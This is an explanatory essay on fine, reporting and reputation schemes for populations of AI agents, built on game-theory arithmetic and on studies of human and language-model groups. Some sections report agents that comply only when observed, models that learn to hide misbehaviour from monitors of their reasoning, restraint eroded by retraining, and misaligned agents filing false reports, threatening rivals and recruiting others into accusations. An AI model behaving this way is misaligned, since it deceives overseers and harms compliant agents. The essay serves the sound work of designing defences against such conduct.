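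In one scheme for the five-agent game, each contributor spends 2 tokens on fines whenever an agent deviates. Each token spent removes three from the deviants, split equally among them. An enforcer is an agent that both contributes and pays for fines.

| Enforcers | Deviants | Fine on each deviant | Each enforcer ends with | Each deviant ends with | A deviant would get by becoming an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
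| 5 | 0 | – | 40 | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 30 | 28 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 22 | 35 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 32 | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 26.5 | 14 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | – | 20 | 6 |

### One deviant or one non-enforcer

A lone deviant ends with 28 tokens instead of 40, so it does not gain. The fine is twice the gain from deviating, so enforcers can miss almost half of all deviations and still deter them. The deviant also ends with less than the enforcers' 30, so a developer who copies the highest earner in the group will not copy the deviant.

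A fine of 24 tokens deters an agent that gains the usual 12 by keeping its tokens. If a competitor outside the group pays the agent another 15 to keep them, the agent gains 27 and the fine no longer deters it. Designers should check the fine against the largest gain that any member could have.

The scheme fails the second test, because a contributor that leaves the fining to others ends with 32 tokens instead of 30. A penalty of 3 tokens for not paying toward the fining would reverse this, as long as somebody notices who didn't pay. The designer has to run this test with a deviant in the group, since enforcers and non-enforcers earn the same when there is nobody to fine.

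Failing this test does less damage than failing the first. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) point out in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that an enforcer's disadvantage shrinks as deviants become rare, whereas a contributor always earns less than it would by deviating.

### Starting with few enforcers

The last column of the table shows that a deviant gains by becoming an enforcer only if the other four already enforce. An agent that starts enforcing alone ends with 6 tokens instead of 20. The scheme therefore cannot grow from a single enforcer, so a designer has to start it with at least four.

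That calculation covers one round with a fixed payment of 2 tokens. In a group that stays together, one agent might do better by paying much more. It has to spend more than 16 tokens in total to take more than 12 from each of four deviants. If all four then contribute, it gains 32 tokens in every later round. A lone contributor has only 8 tokens left after the round, so it would need savings, and the deviants would have to believe that it could pay to punish them again.

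Henrich and Boyd, citing earlier work by Boyd and Richerson, write that when punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment can spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. Once one agent's punishment makes the others comply, a second agent gains little by punishing too. The group then depends on one or two members for enforcement, which stops if they leave.

Models of early human groups give more reason to expect stable enforcement. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis found in simulations that agents who cooperate and punish could become common after starting out rare. The same happened in the model of coordinated punishment by Boyd and colleagues when group members were somewhat related. Both models describe small bands of foragers, and a lone enforcer on a platform of mostly strangers has fewer of the advantages that such groups provide.

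### Mistakes

Suppose each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 5% of rounds, perhaps because a message arrives late. No agent slips in 77% of rounds, one slips in 20%, and two or more slip in 2.3%. If enforcers fine every slip, average earnings fall from 40 tokens to 37.6. The missing contributions account for 1 token of that loss and the fines for the other 1.4.

The scheme can survive a single slip. The agent that slipped ended with 28 tokens and will get 40 by contributing again, so the others can expect it to do so. If two agents slip in the same round, neither gains by being the only one to resume contributing, so the others have no reason to expect a recovery. This happens in about one round in 44. If each agent slipped in 1% of rounds instead of 5%, it would happen in about one round in 1,000, and the scheme would last about 23 times as long.

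Enforcement is more fragile when agents don't think ahead. An agent that expects the next round to repeat the last will deviate after another agent slips once, because it would get 35 tokens as the second deviant and 30 as an enforcer. A designer can reduce this risk by promptly announcing that the agent that slipped is contributing again.

Mistakes also give non-enforcers a permanent advantage. If each agent slips 5% of the time, at least one of an enforcer's four partners slips in 19% of rounds, so the enforcer spends about 0.37 tokens a round that a non-enforcer saves. In the model by Boyd and colleagues, mistakes leave defection as the only stable strategy within a group. Punishment survives in the model because groups also compete, and those with more cooperators tend to replace the rest. A developer can imitate this competition by copying whole groups according to their total earnings.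 A group that keeps enforcing earns about 188 tokens a round despite its mistakes, compared with 100 for a group whose members all keep their tokens.

### The number of deviants that breaks the scheme

A second deviant is enough to make enforcement collapse, as it was for a standing fund without a reserve. The three remaining enforcers' 6 tokens take only 9 from each deviant, less than the 12 it gained, so neither has a reason to return. Each enforcer now has 22 tokens and could have 32 by deviating. As the enforcers leave, the fine on each deviant falls to 4 tokens and then to 1.5, and the group ends with 20 tokens each.

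Two in five is therefore the scheme's tipping point, where deviance starts to spread instead of dying out. The two agents that start the collapse also lose, getting 35 tokens instead of the original 40. Agents that think ahead would not do this deliberately, but an operator might trigger it accidentally by replacing two contributors in the same week.

A scheme that easily deters ordinary deviants can collapse if a single agent cannot be deterred. Suppose one of five members keeps its tokens whatever it loses. The other four each have 30 tokens after paying to fine it, but any of them could have 35 by joining it, because the two would then share the fines. Expelling the undeterred agent solves the problem. The remaining four can earn 40 tokens each, and a new deviant among them would gain 10 tokens but lose 18.

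Enforcers can raise the tipping point by spending more, but the amount each must spend rises quickly with the number of deviants. To make two deviants lose more than they gained, three enforcers must each spend more than 2.67 tokens. Against three deviants, two enforcers must each spend more than 6. Against four, the one remaining enforcer would need to spend more than 16 tokens but has only 8.

A cheaper remedy is for the enforcers to announce the order in which they will fine deviants, say agent A before agent B, and spend everything on the first deviant in the list. If both deviate, A loses 18 tokens, so A does better to contribute. B can work this out, so it expects to be the only deviant and to lose at least 18 tokens if it deviates. The enforcers' 6 tokens now deter both agents, which they failed to do when split between the two. The scheme would still fail against three deviants, because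 two enforcers can remove only 12 tokens.

Enforcement can fail at a smaller share of deviants in larger groups. In the 50-agent version of the game, deviating gains 19.2 tokens. If every enforcer spends up to 2 tokens on punishment, 11 deviants lose about 21 tokens each, but 12 lose only 19 each, which is less than they gain. Enforcement therefore fails when deviants make up 24% of the group, whereas in the five-agent game it holds at 20% and fails at 40%.

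### Minorities among language-model agents

Committed minorities can change the behaviour of language-model agents, although the experiments so far have not included sanctions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on a shared name. The researchers then added agents that always chose a different name. Once this committed group was large enough, the rest of the population adopted its name. The size required varied widely between models and conventions.

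A naming convention is, in one respect, easier to overturn than a rule against stealing. Agents gain nothing by using the old name once their partners have switched, while contributors to a common pot still benefit from one another's contributions. But agents are tempted from the start to withhold contributions, whereas they have no temptation to abandon a name that works. The thresholds for conventions therefore can't be used to estimate the threshold for a scheme of fines, though they do show that a threshold measured with one model may be badly wrong for another.

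In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied populations of 104 agents. They usually told five "stubborn" agents never to change their position and gave the others ordinary personas. In one experiment, the agents played a five-round prisoner's dilemma in which the five stubborn agents always defected. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got 0.

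With GPT-5.5, agents cooperated in 83.0% of their choices, compared with 95.4% in a population without extremists. With GLM-4.7, they cooperated in 65.4% instead of 77.9%. These averages include the five extremists. If those five always defected, their choices alone would have lowered the GPT-5.5 figure to 90.8%, so somewhat more than half of the drop came from the other 99 agents, which cooperated about 87% of the time. Cooperation fell but did not collapse within five rounds. The agents could neither fine nor expel the defectors, so the experiment shows roughly how much damage an enforcement scheme would have to prevent.

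The other experiments seem to show much stronger effects. In a simulated financial crisis, agents rated their inclination to panic on seven-point scales. Average ratings rose by 2.80 points with one extremist in the population and by 2.83 with ten. If one agent in 104 had really caused that shift, the tipping point would be below 1%.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because Chen and colleagues measured the change from a survey taken before the agents had interacted. Agents that spend several rounds discussing defaults and hidden losses may grow more alarmed without any extremist's help. Ten extremists also had no more effect than one, which suggests that something else caused most of the shift. Running the same discussion without extremists would show how much of the shift occurs without them. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them went through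 the same procedure. In an election scenario, ratings moved by 2.8 to 2.9 points with three of the models and by 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A designer can copy the better part of this method by replacing contributors with stubborn deviants one at a time, keeping an identical group without deviants for comparison, and recording how many deviants it takes before the others stop contributing. The designer should repeat the test whenever an operator changes the underlying model.

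### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

A scheme can pass every one of these tests while enforcing a bad rule. The classic result is in the title of a paper by Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. They considered agents that follow a rule, punish those who break it, and also punish those who fail to punish. When nearly everyone behaves this way, no agent gains by doing otherwise, provided that punishment hurts enough:

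*probability of detection × loss when punished > cost of complying + cost of punishing others.*

The condition does not depend on what the rule achieves. Suppose the five agents must each throw away 5 tokens after every round. Each ends the round with 35 tokens instead of 40, and nobody benefits. An agent that keeps the 5 tokens loses 24 in fines. One that throws them away but refuses to fine a violator saves 2 tokens, but loses 18 if the other three enforcers fine it. The group will keep destroying 25 tokens a round, with each member acting sensibly given what the others do.

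With these fines and perfect detection, the group could sustain a rule that costs each member almost 22 tokens. Members would then end with about 18, less than if they had never pooled anything.

The result depends on agents also punishing non-punishers. Otherwise, they would gradually stop enforcing the pointless rule, just as they would a useful one. Remedies for second-order free riding thus protect bad rules as well as good ones, as Panchanathan and Boyd found for withholding help.

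The theorem concerns which rules last once they are common, so it does not imply that groups will drift into arbitrary rules or that all rules are equally likely to take hold. The ability to leave also limits what a group can impose on its members. An agent on its own keeps 20 tokens, so every member would leave a group whose rule costs more than 20. If another group accepts newcomers and contributes to a pot without throwing anything away, a group whose rule costs even 5 tokens will lose members. This limit no longer applies if one platform controls all access.

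Such a system doesn't protect harmless outliers. Suppose an agent contributes in full but also has a harmless project worth 12 tokens to it. If the rule forbids such projects, a fine of 24 will deter the agent just as it deters a free rider that gains 12 by keeping its contribution. Stopping the free rider raises the group's total by 20 tokens, but stopping the outlier lowers it by 12. Enforcers can't see this difference in their records, because in both cases the rule is clear, the sanction works and violations are rare.

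The designer can test whether a rule helps the group by running a copy of the group without it. Removing a rule that makes the five agents contribute eventually lowers their total from 200 tokens to 100, while removing one that makes them throw tokens away raises it from 175 to 200. The comparison should include what outliers gain from their own projects in addition to the common pot.

### How pointless rules begin, and what they might be good for

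Sasaki and colleagues speculate about how a rule could arise from an undeserved punishment. People who believe that bad agents get punished tend to infer that punished agents are bad, which does not follow. Suppose that enforcers punish 90% of violators and 5% of innocent agents, and that 2% of agents are violators. Only 27% of punished agents are then violators, but an observer who confuses the probability that a violator is punished with the probability that a punished agent is a violator will put the figure at 90%.

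A would-be enforcer could exploit this by punishing an outsider who cannot hit back. Onlookers search for whatever makes the outsider different, conclude that this must have been the offence, and begin to treat it as one. Sasaki and colleagues support the idea with philosophical argument, not simulations or data, but any agent that learns a group's rules by watching whom the group punishes does have this weakness.

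Researchers had built agents that learn in roughly this way before such experiments moved to language models. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) gives a reason why groups might benefit from "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Serious violations are rare, so members often cannot tell whether others would still punish one. If someone breaks a serious rule once in 100 rounds and a silly one once in five, the silly rule gives members 20 times as many chances to see whether enforcement works. In the paper's simulations, silly rules made groups more robust when members' confidence in enforcement was shaken.

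In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022), agents learned by trial and error to forage for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents could punish them. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, raised average returns further, because agents got more practice at enforcement and learned to comply sooner.

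In both studies the pointless rule was useful because it produced violations to respond to. Drills do the same without suppressing harmless conduct, and the designer can stop them at any time, whereas a pointless rule is harder to withdraw once agents punish one another for not enforcing it.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) had agents work out the rules themselves. Each agent could see every sanction in the population, learned from them which behaviour the group approved of, and had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they solved free-rider problems. But such agents copy whatever punishment they see, so after an early run of mistaken sanctions they could learn a useless norm as readily as they would a good one.

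Language models have since produced arbitrary conventions without sanctions. In the naming experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, populations could consistently favour one name even when individual agents showed no preference among the names. Testing agents individually would therefore not have revealed which convention a population would adopt.

### Compliance while someone is watching

Stable enforcement produces good behaviour, but this does not show that the agents are well disposed. Selection retains any agent that behaves well when observed, regardless of how it would behave unobserved.

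An agent that contributes only when it expects enforcers to be watching can earn more than one that always contributes. In a group of contributors, both earn 40 tokens in an observed round. If one round in ten is unobserved and the first agent can recognise it, that agent keeps its tokens and ends the round with 52, while its partners end with 32. Over time it averages 41.2 tokens per round and they average 39.2. A developer who copies high earners will therefore select for agents that can detect when they are unobserved.

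Penalties can have the same effect during training. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

Secretly checking rounds that appear unobserved makes this strategy less profitable, but does not show what the agent would do if it were sure no one was watching.

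The theory of Brennan and colleagues suggests a more revealing test. They compare two agents. The first gives fixed weights to its task and to a rule of conduct, while the second has learned, case by case, whether people reward doing the task or following the rule. As the task becomes more valuable, the first agent breaks the rule more often, even in situations where people never want it broken. The second does not respond to the task's value. An evaluator can therefore keep the rule and the agent's history the same, raise the reward for breaking the rule, and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

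In the five-agent game, an agent gains 12 by keeping its tokens. The evaluator could raise this gain to 23 and then to 25. An agent that only weighs the gain against a fine of 24 will contribute when the gain is 23 and keep its tokens when it is 25. An agent that contributes in both cases either has another reason to follow the rule or has worked out that somebody is testing it.

### Later training can undo restraint

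Even an agent that has learned restraint may later lose it. Brennan and colleagues analyse an agent that learns to follow a rule among people and then enters a training environment where an automated scorer checks only whether it completed its task, and where every occasion rewards the conduct that people never wanted.

Their agent learns by counting. In a given kind of situation, it puts the task before the rule with probability

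*(1 + occasions that rewarded the task) ÷ (2 + all occasions).*

After people have rewarded the rule on 100 occasions, the probability of a violation is 1 in 102, or about 1%. If they then reward only the task on another 100 occasions, the probability rises to one half.

| Occasions that rewarded the rule | Task-only occasions until the agent breaks the rule at least half the time | Task-only occasions until a first violation is more likely than not |
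|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one decision on each occasion. With 100 times as much experience, the agent's general disposition takes 100 times as long to reverse, but the first violation is delayed less than tenfold. Deploying more copies brings the first violation forward. If 100 copies are running and the evaluator checks them all, an agent with 1,000 past occasions is more likely than not to produce a violation after about four more occasions, instead of 37.

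An agent that forgets will keep following a rule only if it keeps returning to an environment that rewards the rule. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the latest occasion rewarded. Seven task-only occasions are enough to make it break the rule more often than not, however long it spent among people beforehand.

Mixing a few reminders into later training would not be enough, even for an agent that remembers everything. In the long run, such an agent takes each action as often as the environment rewards that action. If the environment rewards following the rule on one occasion in ten and rewards the task instead on the rest, the agent will eventually break the rule nine times in ten. To keep the agent following the rule, the scorer has to reward compliance in practically every case where the rule applies.

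The agent in this model is much simpler than a language model, and the rewards in it come from people or scorers rather than from other agents' fines. But operators do retrain their agents, often on narrow measures of success, and other members of the population may never hear about it. An agent's good record from before retraining could then mislead them. A platform can require operators to report retraining. It can then mark the agent's record and repeat the tests, including the one that raises the reward for breaking the rule.

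The alternative is to build in a rule so firmly that no later experience can change it. In the model, agents never violate such a rule, but they also cannot adapt if the designer was wrong. If people want the forbidden action on one occasion in 20, and they keep only copies that did what they wanted, a population that never takes the action survives for an average of 20 occasions.

Very strong but revisable rules carry much the same risk. Suppose an agent starts with a belief in the rule worth about 10,000 observations. If people never want the rule broken, the expected number of violations over 139 occasions falls from 4.5 to 0.014. If they want it broken on one occasion in 20, a deployment of 100 copies has a 0.1% chance of surviving those 139 occasions, compared with 92% for copies that start without a strong belief either way. Prohibitions therefore suit conduct that is plainly harmful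 and would be disastrous even once, but they are a poor way to enforce a rule whose only justification is that everyone already follows it.

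## Preventing false reports and punishment of cooperators

Enforcing a good rule can still do harm, because some sanctions fall on agents that followed it. Enforcers may punish these agents by mistake or on purpose, and the two problems need different remedies.

### When most of the accused are innocent

When few agents are deviants, most of those punished can be innocent. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 agents, 20 of them deviants, and catches 90% of the deviants but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. An operator that expels every flagged agent would remove 18 deviants and 49 innocent agents.

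The mistaken expulsions outnumber the correct ones because there are 49 innocent agents for every deviant. For a given detector, the proportion of expulsions that are mistaken depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the population that is deviant.

| Deviants among 1,000 agents | Deviants expelled | Innocent agents expelled | Share of expulsions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
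| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

Better enforcement makes deviants rarer, so a flag becomes weaker evidence of guilt. A designer who tests a detector on a sample that is half deviants may badly misjudge how it will perform in use.

If the 1,000 agents play the five-agent game with at most one deviant per group, expelling a deviant raises each of the other four members from 32 tokens a round to 40. The 18 correct expulsions therefore give contributors 576 more tokens a round. A contributor that the operator expels by mistake drops from 40 tokens to 20, so the 49 mistakenly expelled contributors lose about 980 in total. Contributors as a whole would have been better off if the operator had ignored the detector.

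Scanning more often flags more innocent agents. If the detector checks everyone each round and its mistakes are independent, it will have flagged more than half of the innocent agents at least once after 14 rounds.

If a second check before expulsion has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 16 of the 18 deviants and only two or three of the 49 innocent agents. Contributors then gain about 518 tokens a round from correct expulsions and lose about 49 from mistaken ones. The operator has to run this check on only 67 agents, so it can use a slower and more expensive method.

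### Punishing cooperators on purpose

Some people pay to fine those who cooperate, which is called *antisocial punishment*. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) measured it among 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played Fehr and Gächter's public goods game for ten rounds without fines and ten rounds in which each token spent on a fine took three from the target. The groups stayed together, and nobody learned who had fined them. The experimenters classed a fine as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

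The table lists eight of the cities, starting with the one that had the least antisocial punishment.

| City | Average contribution without fines (out of 20) | Average contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

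Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students punished free riders to a fairly similar degree everywhere, but in some cities they were just as harsh on people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Average contributions tended to be lower in cities with more of this antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90 across the 16 cities).

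The deterrence condition explains much of this, because fines on contributors weaken deterrence just as mistaken convictions do. Suppose deviants in the five-agent game always lose 24 tokens. If contributors also have an even chance of losing 24, deviating adds only 12 tokens to an agent's expected loss, which equals the gain from deviating. If contributors are as likely to be fined as deviants, no fine of any size deters deviation. Consistent with this, Herrmann and colleagues found that fined free riders raised their contributions less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

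Revenge partly explains antisocial fines. People who had been fined in one round handed out more of them in the next, presumably because they suspected high contributors of having fined them. But revenge was clearly significant in only seven of the 16 cities, and Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives. A fine takes three times as much from the target as the punisher spends, so a competitive person can use it to get ahead of the target. Low contributors may resent people who make them look bad. Some people may punish any departure from what the group usually does, which would put even an unusually generous agent at risk.

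Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, and they have exceptions. Herbert Gintis suggested a link with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that students in Chengdu rarely punished cooperators, even though China scores poorly on civil liberties and political rights.

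Most earlier experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment is comparatively rare, so they give a favourable picture of letting anyone fine anyone else. A designer has no particular reason to expect AI agents to behave like the participants in those experiments.

### Whether this defeats the case for punishment

Most of the models in earlier sections let agents punish only those who break the rule. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed this restriction from the voluntary game, in which agents may stay out for a fixed income. An agent can contribute, deviate or stay out, and separately choose whether to punish each of those three types, which gives 24 strategies. With all 24 available, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial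 punishment under a wide range of conditions. Most of this antisocial punishment came from agents that stayed out, according to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025).

Punishing contributors can protect agents that stay out of a shared pot from being outcompeted. Suppose staying out earns 25 tokens, and two contributors meet three outsiders. Without fines, the contributors share their doubled pot and get 40 each, so others would soon copy them. But if each outsider spends 2 tokens on fining each contributor, each contributor loses 18 and ends with 22. Each outsider ends with even less, 21, but while contributors are rare, most outsiders never meet one and keep their 25 tokens, so contributing doesn't spread. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is mainly a way for agents to protect themselves against competitors. They also report that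 the results of their experiments with people fit the model.

García and Traulsen replied in 2012 that cooperation recovers if agents that opt out of the game can neither punish nor be punished. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand found that this remedy works only if agents seldom try new strategies at random. When agents do so often, about as many punish contributors as punish deviants, and the effects cancel out. In simulations with 100 agents and the full set of strategies, punishment did not promote cooperation, whether or not participation was voluntary.

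That result depends on Hauser and colleagues' assumption that every new strategy is equally likely to appear, which makes a newcomer as likely to attack contributors as to attack deviants. Developers of AI agents do not choose instructions this way, and a platform whose default agent fines only rule-breakers would start with a very different mix of strategies. But operators who profit from attacking cooperators will not keep the default.

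Another reply is that deviants have an incentive to free-ride on each other, because each gains when contributors are driven away but earns more if other deviants do the punishing. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) models agents that interact only with their neighbours and finds that this free-riding can undo the damage done by antisocial punishment. If the return from the pot is high enough for contributors to survive by clustering together, antisocial punishment doesn't stop them.

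The effect of antisocial punishment also depends on the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where such punishment tends to be high. In an ordinary public goods game, it harmed cooperation, as expected. In a second game, the group's result depended on its smallest contribution, as when one careless reviewer lets an error through. People punished less in this game, and fines left them substantially better off. Peer fines may therefore be less risky among agents whose result depends on their weakest member than among agents whose contributions are added up.

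In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) used a model that allows every strategy. Coordinated punishment of deviants could emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic agents limited how long it lasted.

The replies show that punishment can still work in some circumstances, but they don't establish that it works when anyone may fine anyone for any reason. A software platform can prevent this by rejecting any fine whose target has no recorded violation. A deviant that wants to harm a cooperator with a fine then has to get a violation recorded against the cooperator, which it can attempt by filing a false report.

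### Misaligned agents that report their rivals

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how language-model agents use a reporting system. They built three simulated environments, gave the agents written norms adapted from real policies, and let them report one another for up to 15 rounds. An agent removed after a report earned nothing from then on.

- **Advertising.** Between 16 and 64 agents each post an advertisement for a product. Sixty-four simulated users vote for the posts they like best, and votes are the agents' reward.
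- **Chatbots.** The same number of agents meet in pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner scores a point.
- **Fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish. Each may catch up to 100 per round, and the stock regrows unless the agents deplete it.

Half of the agents in each population were misaligned. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the three environments, for the misaligned half, and on good advice and secure code for the other half. In three other versions, they used the model without this fine-tuning and gave the misaligned half an aggressive prompt. The mildest prompt told agents to win at all costs, the next hinted at abusing the reporting system, and the harshest explicitly told agents to use reports to remove competitors.

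The fine-tuned agents broke the norms more often than the well-behaved agents. In the advertising and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because it sold a similar product. A few sent messages threatening rivals or asking others to join a report. When any report led to removal, these two environments lost compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones.

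In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to what a reporter stands to gain. The agents that break the fishery's norms also do the most damage to everyone else's catch. At the simulation's growth rate, the stock can regrow by at most 225 fish a round, so 20 agents can each take about 11 without depleting it. Removing an agent that takes 100 therefore saves far more fish than removing one that takes 11. Advertisers, by contrast, all compete for the same votes, so a misaligned agent gains as much from removing an honest rival as from removing a dishonest one.

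A difference in base rates doesn't seem to explain the result. In samples of transcripts, the study's main judge, a language model, found violations by 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot environment, so random accusations would have been right about equally often in both. Agents may still find it easier to accuse accurately in the fishery, because they can see everyone's catch as a number, whereas in the chatbot environment they have to interpret a rival's answer.

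In the fishery, the prompted agents filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned agents, even when told only to win at all costs, and so many agents were removed that the simulation collapsed within three rounds. Both groups could see the same catches, so accurate information alone doesn't produce accurate reports. A designer can't count on the incentives in a shared resource to keep reporters honest if an operator may have told its agent to attack competitors.

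Agents fine-tuned on 20,000 examples filed more false reports than those fine-tuned on 10,000. Adding more agents or letting advertisers see more of their rivals' posts did not make false reports noticeably more common. The main findings also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms that rely on voluntary reports and punish by removal but differ in how they treat the evidence.

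1. **Naive** removes every agent that another agent reports.
2. **Checked** sends each report to a small language model, which reads the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. It removes the target only if the model is confident of a violation. A false report costs the reporter nothing, so it can try again in the next round.
3. **Backfire** adds a penalty to Checked by removing the reporter if the model rejects the report.
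4. **RepVote** gives each agent a score for the reliability of its past reports. A report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target. When the total reaches two-thirds, the model checks the target, the scores of all contributing reporters change and the total returns to zero.
5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each false report carries more weight in the score than the one before.

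If *v* is the number of an agent's reports that the model has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected, the RepVote score is

*(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f).*

A new agent starts at two-thirds, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. To make false reports count three times as much as valid ones, a designer can replace *f* with 3*f*. EscRepVote goes further. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which makes the score

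*(2 + v) ÷ [3 + v + 3 × f(f + 1)/2].*

An agent with 2 valid and 4 false reports has a RepVote score of 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. If false reports count triple, the score is 4 ÷ 17, or 0.24. If the weight also escalates with each false report, the four count as 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 30, and the score is 4 ÷ 35, or 0.11.

| | Equal weights (RepVote) | False reports count triple | Triple and escalating (EscRepVote) |
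|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 2 valid and 4 false reports | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Agents with that score needed to trigger a check | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Valid reports needed to offset 4 false ones | 8 | 24 | 60 |
| Most false reports among 300 without falling below two-thirds | 100 | 42 | 9 |

The last two rows follow from conditions that Ye and Steinhardt derive for keeping a score at or above its starting value. With equal weights, an abuser can file two valid reports for every false one and keep full influence indefinitely. Counting false reports triple raises the requirement to six valid reports, but it stays fixed however many false reports the abuser files. Under escalation, each further false report takes more valid reports to offset than the last, so an agent that keeps filing false reports at a steady rate eventually loses its influence.

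Honest agents also make mistakes, and over a long period the same formula leaves them with almost no influence. A reporter that is wrong one time in ten has an EscRepVote score of 0.73 after 10 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. The last score is the same as that of a new agent that has filed only four reports, all false. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show this decline. A designer could prevent it by counting only each agent's latest 20 reports. An honest reporter with 18 valid and 2 false reports would then keep a score of about 0.67, while an agent whose reports are half false would score 0.07.

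### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by how well each one removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 means a mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. They ran each of the 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent eight times.

| Mechanism | Advertising, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned agents | Fishery, fine-tuned agents | Lowest score in any of the 12 settings |
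|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No mechanism performed best in every setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and was only just behind the leaders in the other. In eight settings, it also used less computation for checking than Checked, because reports from discredited agents rarely triggered a check.

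Backfire ranked first five times, more than any other method, always against agents whose prompts hinted at or demanded abuse of the reporting system. Such agents file so many false reports that removing rejected reporters gets rid of them quickly. But Backfire fell below chance against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment. It also removes honest reporters when either they or the checking model makes a mistake. If the model wrongly rejects one valid report in five, an agent that files five valid reports has a 67% chance of being removed. EscRepVote avoids this because a false report never removes the reporter. A designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect should therefore prefer EscRepVote, while one who expects blatant abuse has some reason to choose Backfire.

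Small differences between the scores mean little, since EscRepVote scored 2.76 against fine-tuned advertisers in the main experiment but 3.40 with the same settings in a further test, which had four runs per setting. That test also varied how heavily false reports counted. Triple weight did best in six of nine settings, and single weight in none.

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified and that real agents are not purely good or bad. A sophisticated adversary could also target the checking model directly. They did not set out to test this, although their harshest prompt told agents to invent convincing justifications for their reports. They varied only how a mechanism weighs reports, and did not test milder penalties or other ways of collecting evidence. Their mathematical analysis covers one agent that files false reports at a constant rate, so it doesn't cover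 groups that coordinate their accusations or agents that adapt to their current score.

The experiments also don't show which mechanism would do best when few agents are misaligned. With half of the population misaligned, even a mediocre detector is right most of the time. If only 2% of agents were misaligned, there would be fewer malicious reports, but honest mistakes would make up a much larger share of all reports.

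### Choosing safeguards

Verification should come first, since the other safeguards depend on it. Ye and Steinhardt suggest running a filter that uses little compute, then a judge that uses more. The second check in the opening example worked this way and reduced wrongful expulsions from 49 to two or three. The judge should use different evidence from the filter, or at least a different model, so that it doesn't repeat the filter's mistakes.

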